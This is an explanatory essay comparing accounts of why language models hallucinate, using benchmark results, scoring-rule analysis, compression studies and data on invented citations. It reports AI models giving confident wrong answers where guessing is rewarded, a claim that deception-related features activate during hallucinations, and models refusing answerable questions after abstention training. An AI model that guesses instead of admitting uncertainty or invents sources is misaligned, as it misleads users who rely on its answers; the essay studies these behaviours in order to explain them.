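| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three training sets contained equally many refusals, yet the model declined far more often when its training answers contained only facts it knew. This supports Schulman's explanation. However, the results were almost the same whether the model knew 50% or 0% of the facts, so a training set that is half unfamiliar seems to cause nearly all of the drop in refusals. The experiment covers one small model and one dataset, and the answers in the first set also contained more claims on average (16.5, compared with 12.6 in the last).

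### Why guessing wins on most tests

The second part of the training account is that grading can reward guessing. Suppose a right answer scores one point and anything else, including "I don't know", scores zero. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering scores p points on average, so guessing beats "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. A blind guess at a birthday, for example, scores 1/365 of a point on average.

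A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error, with "I don't know" still worth zero. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9. With a penalty of 3, a blind guess at a birthday loses almost 3 points on average.

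Few influential tests have such a penalty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten that appear on popular leaderboards or in developers' reports, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

In their summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA.

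| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse the order. With a penalty of 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 and o4-mini −51, both lower than the 0 that a model would get by declining every question.

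Newer models can be highly accurate and still guess often. Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 reached 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. This was the highest score so far, but the model's "hallucination rate" was 86%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, so GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and left about 6% without a full answer.

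How much of this behavior results from grading is less certain. Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations influence models through developers, who choose training data, methods and finished models partly by evaluation scores. The influence is more direct when the same right-or-wrong score is the reward in reinforcement learning. But Kalai and colleagues base their argument on incentives, and they didn't train one model under two scoring rules and compare the results. The many refusals of gpt-5-thinking-mini also show that a developer can train a model to abstain while the usual leaderboards still reward guessing.

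### Telling models the penalty

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric, changes which models look best. They first gave four leading models the 4,326 SimpleQA questions without a scoring rule. They then added a check in which each model answered twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's rounded scores.

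| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. Kalai and colleagues then stated the rule in each question, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points. With no penalty, they told the models to always answer and used the second attempt to pick the better of two answers. The check then raised every model's score at every penalty, so a developer would have no reason to reject it.

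Stating the rule also changed the models' behavior without the check. With a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's average score per question from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. In a separate run without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. When instructed to make a best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. The parameters were the same both times, so storage can't explain why the second error rate was almost four times the first.

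However, Kalai and colleagues found that without the check, all four leading models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A model that accurately estimated its chance of being right, and acted on the estimate, would not score below zero on average. These models either estimated their chances badly or failed to use the estimates.

### Are hallucinations just guesses?

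Scott Alexander's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, extends the exam analogy. A student who knows nothing about the cotton gin could still write an essay with an invented inventor, date and historian, on the tiny chance of being right. Most students don't, because they would be embarrassed. Alexander argues that a model has no such embarrassment and that training rewards right guesses without punishing wrong ones. He concludes that a model starts out guessing every time and that post-training makes it guess less often.

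The analogy suits tests that score only accuracy, but not pretraining, which uses log loss and so penalizes confident wrong guesses. If a model has no information about a birthday and gives one date a probability of 99%, its expected loss is about 15.1 bits, compared with 8.5 bits if it spreads its probability evenly over the year. Pretraining therefore rewards accurate probabilities, and a guess appears only when the software picks a word from them.

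Alexander also claims that a model making something up "knows" that its answer is probably wrong. The essay supports this with one sentence, which says researchers have seen deception-related features become active during hallucinations. This evidence is weak because a feature that is active on text about lying may also be active on fiction or on any invented detail. To show that the feature marks a deliberate guess, researchers would need to compare its activity before false and true answers, then change that activity and see whether the model guesses less. Alexander stopped using the label "lies," reasoning that the model has no better answer to hide.

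There is better evidence for a weaker form of the claim. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini attempted an additional 62% or so of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. Less than a tenth of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without that instruction. The model evidently had some information about which questions it was likely to get wrong. Yet more than half of the answers it gave without being told to guess were wrong, and Zucchet and colleagues' small models gave high probabilities to false details about strangers. The word "guess" fits errors that the model rates as unlikely to be right, but it fits poorly when the model can't tell an error apart from a stored fact, which is the kind of error that Guo and Li's theorem predicts.

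### What training to abstain can and can't do

A defender of the capacity account can accept most of this and reply that training a model to abstain doesn't give it more storage. Better grading would only move the model along the trade-off in Guo and Li's theorem, towards more refusals and fewer errors.

Becker and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with a method that deletes unknown claims from the training answers. In a biography test, the number of unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but the number of supported ones also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561. Another test mixed answerable questions with questions about things that don't exist. With the new method, the model declined 79% of the unanswerable questions instead of 51%, but it also declined 47% of the answerable ones instead of 24%. Its overall rate of correct decisions rose by less than three percentage points. Some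 refusals of answerable questions may have been sensible, because the model may not have known the answers.

A trade-off between errors and refusals doesn't by itself show that storage is the cause, because any model that estimates its own accuracy imperfectly will decline some questions it could have answered and some it would have guessed correctly. Storage limits how good the trade-off can be, but if a model is well short of that limit, better training can reduce false answers with little or no loss of true ones.

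Becker and colleagues' results for OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, suggest that ordinary fine-tuning leaves a model well short of the accuracy its size allows. Its developers released copies from successive stages of post-training. Between the first stage and the last, the number of supported claims in the model's biographies of 500 people rose slightly, from 4,638 to 4,860, while the number of unsupported claims fell from roughly 10,500 to 4,500, though the model's size didn't change. The comparison isn't perfect, because the final version declined to describe 229 of the people, up from 9, and so must have said more about the others. It may have lost true facts about some people and gained them about others.

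The GPT-5-mini results support the same conclusion. When the model could abstain, it gave 73% fewer wrong answers and 27% fewer right ones than when it guessed. If the wrong answers had been false positives with the same score as facts, as in Guo and Li's theorem, abstaining would have removed equal shares of right and wrong answers. Most of them were therefore not such false positives, though the theorem is about judging statements, not generating them. The errors the model still made when it could abstain are better candidates, but overconfidence learned in training could also explain them.

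Kalai and colleagues add that a model need not be large to identify questions it can't answer. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to determine whether it can answer each one.

Public tests such as SimpleQA can't show how close current models are to the storage limit. They don't reveal which facts a model saw in training, and they record one answer per question, not how many of the plausible falsehoods the model would accept. A decisive experiment would need three measurements:

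- **The bits stored per fact.** Developers could insert invented people with random details into the pretraining text of a large model, repeat them often enough to rule out poor coverage, and calculate from its log loss how much it stored about the details and the names.
- **The two error rates.** They would test what share of the true details the model accepts, and what share of false details, including details about people who never appeared in training.
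- **The best trade-off that training can reach.** They would train copies of the model to abstain to different degrees and record both rates for each copy.

They could then compare the results with the theoretical limit. If a model stored 8 bits per fact and accepted 90% of the true details, the lowest possible false-positive rate would be 1 in 680. If the measured rate were 1 in 600, only more storage, or facts with more structure, could lower it much. A rate of 1 in 20 would be 34 times the limit, so something other than storage would be keeping it that high. They could check this by repeating the experiment with a larger model and the same text. If storage is the constraint, the larger model should achieve a clearly better trade-off.

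## What does each account predict, and do the predictions hold?

Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from tests that researchers ran for other reasons. The table below shows what each account predicts for hallucinations about random facts when only one thing changes. Each column treats one account as the main cause. The training account's column leaves out any effect on the number of gaps in a model's stored knowledge, because that account takes the gaps as given. An asterisk marks a change for which all five accounts predict fewer hallucinations, so a fall alone isn't evidence for one over another.

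| Change | Capacity | Coverage | Access | Representation | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, same training text | Fall: more bits per fact | Stay for facts never seen; fall for rare ones if larger models learn faster | Stay, unless size also improves recall | Fall: more dimensions, so less overlap | Stay: guessing pays as before |
| More exposures to every fact | Stay, once storage is full | Fall: fewer facts are too rare to learn | Fall: more wordings lead to the fact | Stay: all facts grow stronger together | Stay: guessing pays as before |
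| Source text in the prompt* | Fall: the model needn't have stored the fact | Fall: the text fills the gap | Fall: the text supplies the fact or a cue | Fall, but text and stored facts can clash | Fall: the model has less to guess |
| More thinking | Stay: thinking adds no stored facts | Stay: thinking adds no stored facts | Fall: thinking brings out stored facts | Unclear: more computation, but more chances of a clash | Stay, unless training rewards checking |
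| Training to abstain* | Fall, at a cost in true answers | Fall: the model declines questions about unseen facts | Fall, but the model also declines questions about facts it holds | Fall where the internal sign of knowing is accurate | Fall: the training removes the cause |
| Compressing a finished model | Rise: fewer bits per fact | Stay for facts never seen; rise for weakly learned ones | Rise, but hints bring the facts back | Rise: compression adds noise to the overlaps | Stay, unless compression damages learned refusals |

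The capacity and representation columns agree in five of the six rows. This is expected if interference is how a shortage of bits shows up inside a network, but it makes these tests poor at separating the two accounts. In the rows with an asterisk, the useful evidence is the size of the fall and its drawbacks, such as errors that persist even when the model has the source, or true answers it gives up in order to abstain.

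Controlled experiments have tested some of the predictions in the other rows. Increasing the size of small models reduced errors when exposure was equal, as the capacity account predicts. Thinking helped models recall many facts from Wikipedia that they otherwise missed, as the access account predicts.

### Taking storage away from a finished model

Compression reduces a model's storage without changing its training data, so it looks like a good test of the capacity account. Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, either by rounding the parameters to fewer bits (quantization), setting many of them to zero (pruning), or training a smaller model to imitate a larger one (distillation).

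In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 9,696 short factual queries, before and after quantization. Rounding to 8 bits lowered the accuracy of the two Qwen2.5 models by at most a quarter of a percentage point. Rounding to 4 bits usually lowered their accuracy by about 3 points, and lowered that of Llama 3 8B by between 5 and 6.

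Accuracy fell most on the kinds of fact that the original models already often got wrong. After one type of 4-bit rounding, the smaller Qwen model still named every capital city correctly, but its accuracy fell from 49% to 39% on companies' chief executives and from 39% to 32% on people's mothers. The capacity account predicts this pattern if a model stores common facts most securely. The access and representation accounts predict it too, because rounding adds noise, which can make a wrong answer more probable than the right one if their probabilities were already close.

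The losses are smaller than we would expect if these models were full. Rounding to 4 bits removed nearly two thirds of the stored knowledge in Allen-Zhu and Li's models, but the models in the quantization study usually lost only 3% to 8% of their right answers. Either the models in the study stored their knowledge less densely, or most of the queries were about facts common enough to survive. A test on obscure facts, such as the ones Li used, would help decide between these explanations.

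Accuracy depended on more than the number of bits. One 4-bit version of the larger Qwen model fell from 73% accuracy to 25%, while two other 4-bit versions lost less than 3 points. All three had about the same space for facts, so the large drop must have come from how the software did the rounding.

Quantization sometimes raised accuracy. On questions that require two facts, such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?", Llama 3 8B was right 4% of the time and two quantized versions about 20%. Rounding can't add facts, so if the gain is real, the original model held those facts and failed to use them, which would support the access account. But a gain this large could also come from differences in how the versions phrase their answers, and Qwen showed no comparable gain.

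Wang and colleagues counted only right answers. Their results therefore don't show whether the compressed models made up more facts or declined to answer more often, which is the question that matters most for hallucination.

Compression also damages more than stored facts. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of pruning, quantization and distillation, reports that accuracy on multiple-choice tests of knowledge was preserved best under all three. Pruned and distilled models did much worse at reasoning, at following instructions and in languages other than English. A compressed model that gives more false answers may therefore have kept the facts but lost the ability to follow an instruction such as "say so if you don't know".

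Multiple-choice tests can also hide a loss in a model's ability to produce answers itself. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, pruned Qwen3-8B by setting half its parameters to zero and tested it in nine languages. When the model had to produce an answer itself, its accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions for which the right answer appeared at least once in ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Of the questions that the original model could answer both with and without a list of choices, the pruned model needed the list for 39% in Swahili and 12% in English.

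Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning mostly moves the right answer down the model's ranking and seldom erases it. In one case, the original model dated the discovery of the Azores to "around 1427" and the pruned model to "the 15th century". The second answer was scored as wrong, but it is only vaguer, so some of the measured errors are not hallucinations.

The result gives the access account only limited support, because each prompt included a passage for the model to answer from, so the experiment tested reading more than memory. The pattern also differed in the smaller Qwen3 models, where pruning harmed multiple-choice accuracy at least as much as it harmed free answers. Wen and colleagues hypothesise that small models have less redundancy, so pruning removes information they need. The capacity account would predict the same difference between small and large models for stored facts,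 but testing this would require repeating the experiment without the passages.

The closest test of whether lost information must lead to false answers involves a different kind of memory. While a model reads a prompt, it keeps a working record of the text, called the KV cache, which software can compress to save space. *Compression-Aware Abstention* (2026) describes training a model to decline to answer when this compression has removed the evidence for an answer. Confident wrong answers to such questions fell from 232 to 7. On questions it could still answer, the model gave at least as many right answers as before.

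This is good evidence for the training account, since the model had lost the same information before and after the training. It also shows that abstaining doesn't always reduce the number of true answers. But a missing part of a text may be easier to notice than a birthday missing from the parameters, because the model can compare the question with the remaining text, while the missing birthday may leave no trace.

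### Errors with the source at hand

If missing facts caused every hallucination, a model given the right document would not hallucinate. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test by Fan and colleagues that separates errors in a reference from errors in which the source exists but the model makes up part of its content.

With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's reference error rate on research questions fell from 38.6% to 7%, and its content error rate fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2 Thinking, also with web search, had a similar reference error rate of 6.4% but a content error rate of 51.6%.

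Search removed about four fifths of Claude's reference errors and about two thirds of its content errors. This suggests that most of these errors depended on facts the model lacked or couldn't recall, but it can't show whether the cause was storage, coverage or access. The remaining errors are harder to explain under any of the three accounts. Some may still come from missing facts, because a search can return the wrong page or only an extract, and the model may then fill in the rest from memory.

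Summarization tests avoid this problem by putting the whole document in the prompt. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026*, a blog's comparison of benchmark results, lists error rates of 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 on a summarization test by the company Vectara. GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller model, had a lower rate, 5.5%.

A shortage of stored facts can't explain these errors. The small model's good result suggests instead that extra stored knowledge could raise a model's error rate, since even a true addition usually counts as an error in a summary. CodingFleet also reports that thinking multiplied hallucination rates by two to three across model families. The access account predicts the opposite for questions answered from memory, but a summary requires no recall, and a model that thinks for longer has more opportunities to add material from outside the document.

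Defenders of the capacity account can fairly reply that it was never meant to cover errors of this kind, but that limits how much of hallucination it can explain. The errors give some support to the representation account, since stored facts could override or blend with the information in the text. They also give some support to the training account, if post-training makes models more likely to give a complete answer than one with gaps. These benchmarks record only the errors, so their results can't distinguish between the two accounts.

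Fan and colleagues also found that hallucination rates rose in later rounds of a conversation. They attribute this to the model receiving its own earlier answers as part of the prompt and building on them. None of the five accounts predicts this rise, though any of them could explain the first error.

### Knowing more or guessing less?

A model can lower its rate of false answers by getting more questions right or by declining more of those it would get wrong. Most tests mix the two. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of a benchmarking firm's test of factual knowledge, reports them separately, as accuracy and as the hallucination rate, which covers only the questions a model doesn't get right. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so

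net score = accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy).

Any two of these numbers determine the third. GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record in April 2026, but Artificial Analysis ranked it third on net score, with 20 points, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro (33) and Claude Opus 4.7 (26). Live in the Future reports hallucination rates of 50% for the Gemini model and 36% for the Claude model. The remaining values in the table are calculated with the formula, and the table also includes two later Claude models. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

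| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered almost the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5.5's rate of wrong answers was 15 points higher. A difference in stored knowledge is unlikely to explain this gap, so it supports the training account. However, a model that guesses more will also be right by luck more often, so GPT-5.5 may have somewhat less stored knowledge than its accuracy suggests.

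*KGHaluBench* (2026) contains an even closer match. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, two open models from 2024 of about the same size, each correctly described 38.8% of the things they were asked about, so their breadth of knowledge was also nearly equal. But Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often.

Fable 5.2 made fewer errors than the other Fable model because it got more questions right, not because it declined more. The share of wrong answers fell from 24% to 12%, while the share declined or partly right stayed at 9%. Artificial Analysis had removed questions that were too easy before testing Fable 5.2, which lowered most models' scores, so the real gain in knowledge is probably larger than the table shows.

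This trend supports the accounts that attribute hallucination to missing or inaccessible facts, but it can't distinguish between them. When the test began in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4 led on accuracy then because xAI had increased both its parameters and its pretraining compute. Those increases change storage and exposure together. Fable's scores also come from its highest thinking setting, which may help it recall facts that it otherwise couldn't.

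Other models reached very low hallucination rates by a third route. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest rates on the current test, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it has about 1.7 billion parameters, had the next lowest, at 8%. In September, Artificial Analysis listed the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, at 1%.

If limited storage forced models to hallucinate whenever they lacked a fact, the smallest models should have had the highest hallucination rates. But a tiny model can have a low rate because it has learned to decline almost every question. This is consistent with Guo and Li's theorem, which allows any model to avoid false answers by giving up true ones, but it refutes the looser claim that a model without enough storage has to make up the facts it lacks.

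Gemini 4 clearly does not decline every question, but it may decline some that it would have got right. The three highest net scores all belong to Fable 5.2, and the lowest of them is 64, so Gemini 4's net score is at most 64. Given its 4% hallucination rate, the formula implies that it answered at most about 65% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2. The gap may instead mean that Gemini 4 knows less.

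The accuracy a model loses by abstaining seems to depend on its size. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a reward for "I don't know". A moderate reward considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. The capacity account predicts this advantage for larger models, because they have more bits per fact. The advantage could also arise because larger models are better at judging which of their answers are right.

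Rates that developers publish are less useful for such comparisons because they can change while the model's storage stays the same. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its web page first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later that day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes.

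### Why did invented references become rare?

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited didn't exist. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested this and 49 other well-known findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made up references, but some others still did.

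Queen and Zou count a finding as expired when the trend across models falls to a fifth or less of the original effect. By that standard, the finding about false references could expire while 11% of references were still false. The best models appear to do much better. Turner (2026) describes their rate of false references as "at or approaching zero" in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study.

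Not all hallucinations declined as much. Made-up names of software packages and false statements about niche subjects became less common but did not disappear, and the reversal curse also persisted. The contrast between references and niche subjects fits any account in which models learn common facts first. A model that writes a literature review can choose which works to cite, so it needs to have learned only a few real ones on each topic. A question about a niche subject requires one particular fact, which the model may not have learned.

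Four of the accounts can explain the fall in invented references. Newer models may store more titles, may have seen them more often, may recall them better with thinking, or may have learned to leave out references they are unsure of. Counting the works each model cites would help distinguish these explanations. If the newest models cite as many real works as the older ones cited in total, real or invented, they must know or recall more of them. If they cite far fewer, training to be cautious is the more likely cause.

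Access to the web doesn't remove the problem either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked more than 220,000 web addresses that models and research agents had cited. Between 3% and 13% had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, and had probably never existed. A web address is close to a purely random fact, and a long one takes many bits to store. But an agent that has just opened a page can copy its address, so limited storage is a weak explanation for the addresses that agents make up.

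Invented references have become more common in published work. Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that one in 2,828 cited a nonexistent work in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, count over 1,000 court filings with made-up citations. These figures don't contradict Queen and Zou's results, because they depend on how many people write with AI, which models they use and whether anyone checks the references. They are therefore weak evidence about what a current model has stored.

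The wording of a request also affects how often models invent sources. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four AI systems write 36 academic documents under different instructions. The systems produced more invalid references when the instructions demanded citations more strictly. Without such demands, they invented fewer sources but made unsupported claims more often. An instruction can't change what a model has stored, but it can make a missing citation count as a failure, and the training account predicts that the model will then invent one. However, the sample is small, and a demand for more references also forces a model to go beyond the works it has stored well and cite ones it has barely stored.
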